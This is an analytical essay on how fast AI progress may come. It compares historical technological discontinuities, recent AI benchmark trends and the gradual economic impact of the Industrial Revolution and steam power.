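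AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it is at least 100 years and moderate if it is between 10 and 100. A large number can simply be the result of bad data, since a trend drawn through a few scattered points is a poor guide to where the next one will fall. A researcher therefore also judged whether each departure from the trend was clear, and called it robust if so. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, admits that there are probably many small errors, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of these ten events:

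| Event | Date | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, a steamship | 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
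| Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of carrying passengers or weapons across the Atlantic | 351 (weapons) |
| George Washington Bridge, New York | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
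| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

### Three base rates from one survey

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large robust discontinuity. On average, such jumps made up 14 per cent of the progress in a trend. But each trend had only about one such jump per thousand years of data, or a 1 per cent chance in any given decade.

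A forecaster could use any of these figures as a base rate for AI, depending on the question. The 32 per cent is the chance of a jump somewhere in a technology's recorded history. The 1 per cent is an average across all decades, including many ancient ones when little changed and few people kept records. People who disagree about takeoff care about progress from slightly below human ability to well above it. The 14 per cent is closest to what they need, because Grace reads it as the chance that a given level of progress arrives as part of a large jump.

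All three figures are probably too high for an ordinary technology, since the researchers were looking for trends with jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a list of 50 technologies, 12 of which had plausibly seen a "big" discontinuity. It guesses that a third of the 12 would prove large and robust on closer study, which is 4 in 50, or 8 per cent. Even that may be too high, because the survey's candidates had passed several rounds of selection before anyone tested how robust they were.

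There is also no sign that jumps are becoming more common. Grace counts nine robust events since 1900, including moderate ones, and seven of them happened by 1960.

### Bigger ships, but not better value

Jumps were much more common in the features of products than in their performance or overall value. AI Impacts counts the size of a ship as a feature, the amount of cotton a gin can clean as a measure of performance, and the price of a book as a measure of overall value. The 16 trends in features had 73 of the survey's 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, an average of 4.6 each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Six measures of performance had two discontinuities in total, neither of them large, and three measures of overall value had none.

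Engineers can often push one feature to an extreme by sacrificing the others. The Paris Gun fired shells about 40 kilometres into the air, but its barrel wore out quickly and it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, which failed within weeks, took 16 hours to transmit 98 words. For a 140-character message, it was a jump equal to two thousand years of progress at the previous rate, but a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

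This pattern is consistent with the view of Christiano, who expects smooth progress in how useful AI is but can accept jumps in particular abilities. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers only three trends, and value is so hard to measure that researchers could easily miss a jump in it. A single feature can also turn out to matter most, as energy per kilogram did for the atomic bomb.

### Crossing the Atlantic

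Four of the ten events come from just three trends in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Grace attributes this to a threshold, because even a fast vehicle can't set a record until it can travel the whole distance.

In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of ocean liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But early aeroplanes could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing was at least 1,600 miles. Over the next sixteen years, aircraft got faster much more quickly than ships did, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record jumped so far because aircraft had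 been improving for sixteen years before one made the crossing.

The first missile able to cross the Atlantic was almost bound to beat the old speed record for the crossing by a wide margin. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must gain enough speed early on to cover the whole distance. Grace calculates that the shortest Atlantic crossing needs about 7,000 knots, many times the speed of any aircraft of the 1950s. Someone tracking rocket speeds could still have predicted the jump, because a rocket's range depends on its speed.

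AI could produce a jump in the same way. Suppose that AI systems get steadily better at research but still need a person's help every few hours, which keeps a laboratory from working faster than its staff. Once the systems can finish whole projects without help, the laboratory might suddenly work many times faster, because they would already be much quicker than people at each step. Yudkowsky could point to the jump in output, and Christiano to the steady rise in ability that led to it. To prepare for such a jump, it would be most useful to measure AI's equivalent of an aircraft's range, which may be how long it can work without a person.

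### Jumps that change the pace

By Grace's count, the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year until the 1987 ceramic raised it from about 30 kelvin to over 90. AI Impacts puts the rate after that at 5.7 degrees a year. The number of books produced in western Europe had doubled every 104 years before the printing press and doubled every 43 years afterwards. Grace calls the link between jumps and changes in rate a quick observation that needs checking, but if it is real, people who see a jump should expect further fast progress.

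Sparse data could explain part of it. A measure might rise by 1 unit a year until its growth speeds up to 10 units a year. If historians have a figure only for every second year, the first figure after the change is 20 units higher than the one before. That rise would have taken 20 years at the old rate but took two, so it counts as an 18-year discontinuity, even though the measure grew steadily at the new rate and never jumped.

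Some jumps also did not speed up later progress. After the Pyramid of Djoser, Egyptians built four successively taller pyramids within about a century, the last 146.5 metres high. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The pyramids and the *Great Eastern* took enormous effort but used mostly familiar methods, whereas the ceramic belonged to a new class of materials that other researchers could explore. A jump probably changes the pace for longer when it introduces a new method, but ten cases are too few to be sure.

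### The *Great Eastern* and the shape of the trend

The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, intended it to carry passengers to the Far East, but too few people wanted to go. Its holds were never full, and it lost money for years before its owners sold it to a company that used it to lay the second telegraph cable.

Grace had no complete record of the largest ships, so she compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's biggest warships, which had been about as large as any other ships shortly before. If their size was growing linearly or exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But the warships fit a hyperbola better, a curve that rises so fast that size would become infinite at a definite date, in this case around the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11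 to 13 years ahead, and the discontinuities among the warships vanish.

In a simple version of the curve, size is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is the date when size becomes infinite. If T is 14 years away, the trend will reach five times today's expected size when a fifth of that time is left, so a ship that large built now would be about 11 years early. A ship a thousand times the expected size would still be less than 14 years early. Near the end of a hyperbola, no jump, however large, can be many years ahead of the trend.

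A forecaster could make almost any jump in AI look small by fitting a steep enough curve, but they should first have some reason to expect the curve to continue. The curve that makes the size of the ship *Great Eastern* look ordinary also predicted infinitely large ships within two decades, but by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

### Poor first versions

The size of a jump doesn't show how much an invention mattered when it first appeared. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) drew on his work for the survey. He thinks the first version of a major invention is almost always of little practical use but then improves quickly. He also thinks the breakthrough tends to follow some less famous advances, and that experts usually disagree until the last moment about what will work.

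Korzekwa gives several examples of first versions that performed poorly. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. Alcock and Brown, who made the first nonstop transatlantic flight, crash-landed in Ireland. The first equipment for purifying penicillin didn't make enough to save the first patient, and the first laser was too dim to photograph for publication. Inventors who want to reach a milestone first tend to neglect everything else, and building a crude device also teaches them how to make a better one. The atomic bomb is the clearest exception he knows, and he attributes it to scarce fuel and wartime urgency.

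Some of the improvements that followed were very fast. The brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, but every six months for over fifteen years after the laser was invented in 1960. Doctors performed successful eye surgery with a laser within 18 months of its invention. Progress in computer hardware, by contrast, stayed smooth even when the underlying technology changed.

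Disagreement among experts is probably the most useful pattern for forecasters. Few of the people racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work, and misunderstandings about penicillin delayed its development by about ten years. If AI follows the same course, researchers will still be arguing about whether some powerful ability is possible shortly before somebody demonstrates it, so their disagreement would not be evidence that the ability is far away.

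Korzekwa estimates a roughly 50 per cent chance that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong. His examples also come largely from candidates for discontinuities, which usually have an obvious first version, unlike many important technologies. Which machine was the first computer, for example, depends on how "computer" is defined, and the first transformative AI could be equally hard to identify. If transformative AI does have a poor first version, people might have a year or two to react to it, rather than decades, judging by the laser.

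### What the Wright brothers show

Christiano relied on much the same view of history in his September 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky. He argued that new technologies generally take a lot of work before they are useful, and that the more valuable a technology would be, the more people work on it. He therefore expected AI to improve step by step in each field, passing through a period when it was about as useful as a person. He asked Yudkowsky for past examples of strange prototypes that went straight from doing nothing to doing something important.

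Yudkowsky answered with examples including the Wright brothers, who had built earlier machines, but none that flew under its own power at even a fifth of the speed. He also argued that heavy investment in a field doesn't prevent surprises. In 1903 companies were spending a great deal on ways to travel, but hardly any of it went to the design that worked. He thought the world could likewise be spending a trillion dollars on AI when the decisive system came from a small project outside the mainstream.

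Christiano replied that the Wright brothers' aeroplane had to improve a lot before it mattered, and that aviation grew into a proper industry as planes improved. Few people worked on flight at first because the early machines were worth little.

Both men are right about the aeroplane because they measure different things. A reader's list in the comments on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* rates the Wright brothers' work as a plausible "big" discontinuity, which is fair if the question is whether people could fly. AI Impacts found only one discontinuity of more than ten years in airspeed records between 1903 and 1976, a 19-year one in 1956. Those records begin with the Wright brothers, so the method could not count their first flight as a jump. Aeroplanes did not change the journey from New York to London for passengers until 1919 at the earliest.

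The Wright brothers' flight supports Yudkowsky's claim that a new ability can appear suddenly, but not his claim that its effects will be sudden too. The second claim requires the first working version of AI to be powerful. His reasons for expecting this, chiefly that such an AI could improve itself, come from his view of intelligence and not from the history of aviation. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, similarly argued in the discussion that a prototype's impact depends on the physics of that particular invention, so the usual quality of prototypes is weak evidence about AI. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that nuclear weapons depended on entirely new physics, which was a reason to expect a jump before anyone had tested a weapon. He saw nothing comparable in AI.

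In 2021, when OpenAI's Codex was available only as a free test version, Christiano also predicted that AI coding assistants would improve fairly smoothly from being nearly useless. That is roughly what happened, since it was still unclear in early 2025 whether they saved programmers any time. This counts only slightly against Yudkowsky, who had said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two.

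### Has AI jumped?

The survey includes two AI trends, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years. Ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and Grace finds even a point four years ahead of the trend eye-catching. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the current AI boom, was also only a few years ahead, though the contest had just two years of earlier results for comparison.

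Anyone can apply the same method to newer models with the Epoch Capabilities Index. On Epoch AI's figures, the record rose by 4.2 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and June 2024, or about 3.3 points a year. Then in September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which added 5.9 points in under three months:

$$\frac{5.9}{3.3} - 0.23 \approx 1.6 \text{ years}$$

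This is far short of the ten years needed for even a moderate discontinuity. The estimate also depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an analysis by Epoch AI, finds that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. That implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year, and o1-preview was only about six months ahead of that earlier trend.

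The faster pace has lasted. The record rose from about 136 after o1-preview to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or roughly 15 points a year. At that rate, the 84 days before o1-preview would account for about 3.5 of the 5.9 points it added to the record. Most of the apparent jump was therefore the start of faster growth, and the rest was worth about two months of progress at the new rate. In 14 of the trends in the survey, a sharp change of pace also coincided with what looked like a jump.

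A threshold of ten years' progress suits bridges and ships better than AI. At the earlier rate of 3.3 points a year, o1-preview would have needed to add about 34 points to count as a moderate discontinuity, around four-fifths of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. At the present rate, a new model would need to add about 150 points. Even a two-year jump would now be 30 points, or roughly a hundredfold gain in software efficiency if Cunningham and colleagues are right that each doubling is worth 4.5 points. A jump like that would transform the industry but fall well short of the survey's lowest category. The absence of a ten-year jump is therefore very weak evidence that AI won't surprise people.

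### Why a new test can look abrupt

ARC-AGI-3 gives a very different impression. The ARC Prize Foundation released this test in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model at the release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September.

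The September score comes from the foundation's Standard harness, software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation also reports a score of 99.9 per cent on the same day with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Comparing this score with the one from March would overstate progress over time, because part of the difference comes from the change of harness.

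Even on the same harness, a rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in under six months looks like a jump. Much of that impression comes from the percentage scale, which compresses differences near zero and near 100. One way to correct for this is to convert each score to odds by dividing it by 100 minus the score.

| Date in 2026 | Best score | Score divided by remainder | Average growth since the last row |
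|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.5% | 0.005 | n/a |
| 24 July | 30.2% | 0.43 | About 3.0 times a month |
| 3 September | 62.7% | 1.68 | About 2.7 times a month |

By this measure, progress was extremely fast but fairly steady. Three points can't establish a trend, and the first is so close to zero that a small error would change the growth rate. But the calculation shows how steady improvement could look abrupt. If the ratio tripled every month, the score would have been about 0.02 per cent three months before the release, too low to tell from zero. Three months after September it would be about 98 per cent. Almost the whole visible rise would happen within nine months, with no apparent progress before or after.

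Test design adds to the effect. People want tests that current models fail, so scores on a new test start near the bottom of the scale, and people replace the test when models reach the top. This selection favours abrupt graphs, as did the way AI Impacts chose its trends. Companies may also work especially hard on a famous new test.

A broad index includes easy and hard tests, so scores on some are usually rising while scores on others stay near zero or 100. In a plain average of 40 tests, the whole rise on ARC-AGI-3 would add about 1.6 points. Epoch's index uses a more complicated method than an average, but it smooths out changes on single tests in much the same way, so it could also hide a real jump in one important ability. In 1918 a broad index of aircraft performance would have shown steady progress, and only someone who looked separately at range would have known that the Atlantic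 record was about to be broken.

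## How sudden was the Industrial Revolution?

Measured by national output, a much broader index than Epoch's, the Industrial Revolution was slow. On current estimates, British output grew by less than 2.5 per cent a year throughout the conventional period of 1760 to 1860, while world output today grows by almost 3 per cent. Over that century, however, Britain went from hand spinners and packhorses to cotton mills and thousands of miles of railway. The Industrial Revolution can therefore be cited both by people who expect AI to change the world gradually, because of its growth rates, and by people who expect AI to change nearly everything, because of its result.

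### Slower with each revision

In 1960 the economist Walt Rostow argued that economies industrialise in a short "take-off", and he dated Britain's to 1783–1802. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published their statistics of British growth two years later. According to *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (Berg and Hudson, 1990), Deane and Cole thought that by the early nineteenth century output was growing at about 3 per cent a year and industrial output at about 4 per cent.

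In the 1980s C. Knick Harley and Nicholas Crafts revised these rates sharply downward. Harley thought earlier statisticians had given too much weight to cotton, whose output grew about 23-fold between 1770 and 1815 while most other industries at best tripled theirs. With such a gap, even a small error in the weight matters. Suppose all the other industries together grew by half over those 45 years. Industry as a whole then grew by 1.7 per cent a year if cotton made up 3 per cent of industrial output at the start, and by 2.3 per cent a year if it made up 6 per cent. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, explains that Deane and Cole had also used an unsuitable price index to convert money incomes into real output.

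The table gives growth in per cent a year. The older figures up to 1860 are Charles Feinstein's and relied on Deane and Cole. The 1.1 is his average for 1760 to 1800. Pereira (2010) reports the rates that Crafts and Harley published in 1992. The newer estimates are from Crafts's 2019 paper, which uses a reconstruction by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues for the years before 1855.

| Period | Output, older estimates | Output, Crafts and Harley | Output, newer estimates | Output per hour, newer estimates |
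|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–80 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.48 | 0.46 |
| 1800–30 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.62 | 0.29 |
| 1830–56 | 2.5 | n/a | 2.36 | 1.11 |
| 1856–73 | 2.2 | n/a | 2.38 | 2.06 |

The biggest revision is to output growth from 1800 to 1830, which the newer figures put at about 62 per cent instead of 122 per cent. Output in the mid-nineteenth century is better documented, so slower growth before then means Britain was already richer in 1760 than Deane and Cole believed.

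Economists break growth down further with an equation:

$$\frac{\Delta Y}{Y} = \alpha\,\frac{\Delta K}{K} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\Delta L}{L} + \frac{\Delta A}{A}$$

Here Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and machines, L is hours of work, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. A is total factor productivity, which grows when the same labour and capital produce more. Between 1800 and 1830 capital grew by 1.59 per cent a year and hours by 1.33 per cent, and Crafts sets α at 0.4:

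$$1.62 = 0.4 \times 1.59 + 0.6 \times 1.33 + 0.19$$

Nearly nine-tenths of the growth therefore came from more work and more equipment. Total factor productivity added only 0.19 points a year, compared with Feinstein's estimate of 1.3. Between 1856 and 1873 it added 1.34 points, more than half of all growth. The figures for hours worked are the weakest, and Crafts himself considers them unreliable. Hans-Joachim Voth's alternative figures for hours would mean that output per hour fell between 1760 and 1800.

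### Was it a revolution at all?

In 1982, the year Harley published his lower figures, the economic historian Rondo Cameron called the term "industrial revolution" a misnomer. He thought it had no scientific standing and misrepresented a drawn-out process.

Berg and Hudson doubt that the statistics are good enough to settle how sudden the Industrial Revolution was. To divide the workforce between industries, Crafts relied on tables that Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson had compiled mainly from burial records. Those records contain little information about the occupations of women and children, who were a growing part of the industrial workforce. Lindert warned that the figures for even the large groups in his tables could be wrong by as much as 60 per cent. Crafts's output figures also cover only a sample of industries and leave out food processing, metal wares, chemicals and engineering.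 Many small firms left few records. Berg and Hudson think these gaps lead statisticians to underestimate how quickly productivity rose.

Berg and Hudson also argue that even accurate totals could miss a transformation. Paper makers were moving into mechanised factories while their output grew slowly, whereas coal mining grew at a respectable rate with hand tools. They therefore look for changes in machinery and organisation, the employment of women and children, regional specialisation, and population. The population of Lancashire, the centre of the cotton industry, tripled from about 670,000 at the 1801 census to two million in 1851, while that of England and Wales doubled. Patrick Colquhoun, a London magistrate, wrote in 1806 that the speed of progress in manufacturing over the previous thirty years "exceeds all credibility".

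Later research has narrowed the dispute over the numbers. In 2014 Crafts accepted that Britain had been more industrial in the mid-eighteenth century than he once assumed, which implies that industrial productivity grew faster than he had estimated, though still more slowly than earlier writers had claimed. Broadberry (2010) and his co-authors reconstructed output year by year and found much the same long-run path as Crafts and Harley. Correcting errors in the data is therefore unlikely to revive Rostow's claim of a take-off.

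But Berg and Hudson's argument about what totals can miss doesn't depend on data quality. Deane and Cole's own *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959* already mentions the suspicion that national income totals may obscure the factors that matter. Machines transformed cotton spinning within about thirty years while adding little to national output. The same could happen if AI speeds up first in software and mathematics, as Cunningham and colleagues expect. Anyone who then judged its speed by growth figures would repeat what may have been Cameron's mistake.

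### Steam power from Newcomen to the railways

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built an engine to pump water out of a coal mine near Dudley. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and air pressure pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. The spray also cooled the cylinder, and reheating it wasted much of the next charge of steam. Newcomen engines burned about 30 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower, which was affordable at a coal mine and in few other places.

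In 1769 James Watt patented a steam engine that condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot. This cut coal use to about 12.5 pounds per horsepower-hour. In the 1780s he also made engines that turned a wheel and could drive machinery. Parliament extended his patent to 1800, and by then British engineers had built roughly 2,200 steam engines of all kinds, according to a count by John Kanefsky and John Robey. Watt's firm built fewer than a quarter of them.

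In a 1978 history of steam power, G. N. von Tunzelmann estimated that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 per cent lower without Watt's engines, because their owners could have used Newcomen engines or waterwheels at somewhat greater cost. At the growth rate of the time, Britain would have made up the loss in about a month.

Watt's engines worked at low pressure. High-pressure engines used much less coal, and Arthur Woolf was running them early in the nineteenth century in Cornwall, where coal was expensive. But they needed stronger boilers, and they didn't pay in textile mills until the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. Physicists didn't explain why high pressure worked so well until around 1850. Coal use fell to 5 pounds an hour by the middle of the century and to 2 pounds in the early twentieth. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts,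 2003) gives figures for how much steam power Britain had and what it cost. The costs are for a mill in an area with cheap coal, except the first, which is for a pumping engine at a mine.

| Year | Steam power, horsepower | Water power, horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.40 |
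| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.00 |
| 1907 (cost for 1910) | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.00 |

Crafts uses these costs to estimate how much growth came from better engines. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the yearly cost of a horsepower fell by £3.90 in 1900 prices. Across 9.659 million horsepower, that saved £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of national output. This added about 0.05 percentage points to annual growth over the period. He then adds the effect of investment in engines and does the same for railways.

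On these estimates, steam added 0.01 points a year to the growth of output per worker before 1800 and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution rose to 0.20 points between 1830 and 1850 and 0.38 points between 1850 and 1870, then fell to 0.21. Railways accounted for more than two-thirds of the peak. The estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as factories clustering in cities, but Crafts thinks these would also have come mostly after 1850. In the published version of his paper, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), he dates the peak to about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

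Steam power was nevertheless growing quickly. Total steam horsepower doubled about every 14 years from 1760 to 1830 and every 11 years from 1830 to 1870. It made little difference to the economy for seventy years mainly because it started from almost nothing, as often happens with steady exponential growth. In 1800, someone could have predicted from horsepower figures, but not from national income, that steam would overtake water power within a few decades.

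Steam's impact was also delayed because engines improved slowly. The cost of steam power halved only about every fifty years between 1760 and 1910, before allowing for inflation, and Crafts remarks that the age of steam had no equivalent of Moore's law. AI software triples in efficiency every year, on the estimate used earlier, so steam's delay of eighty or a hundred years is a poor guide to how long AI will take to become good and cheap enough to matter. It may be a better guide to how long people will then take to build and reorganise around AI, but steam's history doesn't show how much of the delay came from each stage.

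### Growth without higher wages

Wages took even longer to pick up than output did. Robert Allen, an economic historian, calls the early nineteenth century "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester in the 1840s. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent, so wages had mostly caught up by 1900.

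Allen attributes the pause in wage growth to the need for capital. New machinery and growing cities required heavy investment, which came out of profits, and profits took a rising share of income until the stock of capital caught up. Crafts argues that wages grew slowly because productivity did. In *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021), he adds that slow wage growth may even count as a good outcome given such rapid population growth, since wages might have fallen in an economy without new industries.

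The revised figures support Crafts up to a point. They show output per hour rising by about a third between 1780 and 1840, so the gap between output and wages was smaller than Allen's 46 per cent suggests. But a third is still well above the 12 per cent rise in wages, and the gap lasted for two generations of workers. If AI raised output quickly and wages lagged by as much, many people would spend their working lives waiting for wages to catch up, even though an economist looking back might call the delay short.

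### Wages, knowledge or coal?

Whether AI is likely to follow a similar course depends on what caused the Industrial Revolution, and historians disagree about the cause. Allen argues that British inventors had more reason to invent because British wages were high by world standards and coal was cheap. A machine that saved labour and burned coal could therefore be profitable in Britain when it would have lost money elsewhere. He calculates that a spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that spun several threads at once, returned about 38 per cent a year in England and 2.5 per cent in France, while in India the return was negative.

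Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider have challenged Allen's premise that labour was expensive. They found that hand spinners, most of them women and children, earned very little, so saving their labour would not have been worth much. If Allen is still right that inventors respond to prices, companies will automate expensive work first wherever chips and electricity are cheap. Forecasters can measure those wages and prices, though they are more useful for predicting which jobs AI will take over than how fast it will improve.

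Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, puts more weight on ideas. For most of history, craftsmen knew that certain methods worked but not why, which made those methods hard to improve. In eighteenth-century Britain, natural philosophers and skilled mechanics began to exchange what Mokyr calls useful knowledge, through lectures, societies and manuals. Each improvement then led to others, and growth no longer faded as it had after earlier inventions. This account fits Watt, who made instruments at Glasgow University and knew the chemist Joseph Black, much better than it fits Richard Arkwright, a barber who became the greatest cotton manufacturer.

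Mokyr's explanation gives the most support to the idea of a fast AI transition. If a better way of producing knowledge started modern growth, a machine that produces knowledge could have a similar effect.

E. A. Wrigley argues that the essential change was in energy. Before coal, nearly all heat and motive power came from plants, through firewood, food and fodder, so the supply of land limited what an economy could produce. Wrigley calculates that replacing the coal Britain burned in 1800 with wood would have taken about a third of the land in England and Wales, and by 1850 one and a half times their whole area. He also notes that Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, who lived through the early Industrial Revolution, all expected growth to end because land was limited. But Londoners had burned coal for centuries before 1760, and waterwheels drove the first cotton mills, so coal explains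 why growth could continue better than it explains why growth began. For AI, an equivalent of limited land would be the limited supply of skilled human work. Removing that limit could allow very fast growth, but only until electricity, materials or something else became the new limit.

### What Mokyr and Crafts have said about AI

In a 2018 essay, *Building Taller Ladders*, Mokyr argued that technology helps science as much as science helps technology, because new instruments let researchers discover what they otherwise couldn't. Telescopes and microscopes did this in the seventeenth century, and he expected computers and AI to do it now. In a 2015 history of the fear that machines will make workers unnecessary, Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth found that the fear is about as old as the Industrial Revolution and had so far proved wrong in the long run, although many workers suffered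 while the economy adjusted.

*Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) describes the essence of the Industrial Revolution as the "invention of a new method of invention", which raised growth in the long run rather than immediately. AI might do the same if it makes research more productive. An IMF article (2025) repeats the idea and suggests that a fourth industrial revolution may be under way.

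Crafts expected AI to take time to affect productivity, but less time than steam or electricity. He gives three reasons in a University of Sussex press release, *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021): companies now spend more on research, capital markets work better, and machine-learning systems "are designed to improve themselves over time". Computers lend some support to the first two reasons, since they added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, nearly twice what steam added in Britain at its peak. In the third, Crafts confuses learning from data, which any machine-learning system does, with designing a better system, which was hardly happening in 2021.

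Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, agrees that technologies such as electricity changed economies gradually and unevenly, and expects much the same of AI in its present role. But if AI came to replace human labour altogether, he thinks its closest precedents would be the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

### A smooth curve that bends

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates Christiano's case for continuous progress with a chart of British GDP. He jokes that he can't find the Industrial Revolution in the chart, only "a nice smooth exponential curve".

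Britain's output grew smoothly but not exponentially, because its growth rate more than tripled between the early eighteenth century and the 1850s. If output had kept growing at its 1700–1760 rate of 0.67 per cent a year, it would have risen less than threefold by 1856, instead of about sevenfold. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, analysed annual data from 1270 to 1913 and found no trend growth in output per person before the 1660s. After that, growth accelerated significantly twice, once before the Industrial Revolution and once after it.

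As Alexander says, a transformation can look smooth from year to year, without a visible jump in world output. But smooth growth may give little warning of what comes next. Output per hour rose by only about 19 per cent from 1760 to 1830, then by 33 per cent in the next 26 years. Even with perfect figures for the whole economy, an economist in 1830 would have found little in them to suggest the railway age was coming. Colquhoun had hardly any figures, but he noticed the change in 1806 because he was paying attention to machines.

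### Ten to a hundred times faster

Many people who expect continuous progress in AI also expect it to be much faster than progress was in the nineteenth century. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, defines a "soft takeoff" as roughly the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. His *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) credits this slogan to Christiano. According to a podcast by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027*, a later scenario by a team that Kokotajlo led, opens by claiming that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had.

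The range is much wider than it sounds. Applied to the century from 1760 to 1860, it gives these times:

| Step | Actual time | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole period, 1760–1860 | 100 years | 10 years | 1 year |
| Watt's patent to his first commercial engines, 1769–76 | 7 years | 8 months | 26 days |
| Watt's patent to steam matching water power, 1769–1830 | 61 years | 6 years | 7 months |
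| Liverpool and Manchester Railway to 7,000 miles of track, 1830 to about 1852 | 22 years | 2.2 years | 11 weeks |
| First Factory Act to the first paid inspectors, 1802–33 | 31 years | 3.1 years | 16 weeks |

British output grew about fivefold over the whole period. Fitting that growth into ten years would require an average of about 18 per cent a year, with output doubling in about three years at its fastest. This would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, described earlier, because output would never double within one year. At a hundred times the original speed, output would grow fivefold in a single year. If this surge started from today's growth rate, no four-year doubling would come before it, and the same slogan would describe a fast takeoff.

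Some of these steps would be easier to speed up than others. Crafts blames steam's long delay partly on the primitive science of the time, and AIs that worked out the theory early might have saved decades. The seven years between Watt's patent and his first commercial engines were harder to avoid, because he needed a partner with money and an accurately bored cylinder. He got the cylinder only after John Wilkinson built a new boring machine in 1774. AIs could have designed that machine sooner, but someone would still have had to build it.

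Construction is even harder to speed up. By 1855 Britain's railways were worth about 30 per cent of a year's national output and had taken 25 years to build, which works out at about 1.2 per cent of that output a year. Building them ten times faster would have taken 12 per cent a year, a heavy burden but perhaps a possible one. Building them a hundred times faster would have taken 120 per cent, more than the country produced, so it would have been possible only with far cheaper construction methods. Much of AI's progress is in software, which needs no such construction, but building chip factories, power stations and robots faster would also take a larger share of each year's output.

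AI can greatly speed up training because a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow, whereas each new British craftsman typically served a seven-year apprenticeship. But the people who manage, check and work alongside those copies would still learn at human speed.

Parliament passed the first Factory Act in 1802 but appointed no paid inspectors until 1833, mostly because mill owners resisted and few voters cared. A determined government could have acted much faster. But if AI changed society ten times as fast as the Industrial Revolution did, the two years that European legislators allowed before enforcing their rules on general-purpose AI would correspond to 20 years of the Industrial Revolution. At a hundred times the speed, they would correspond to 200 years.

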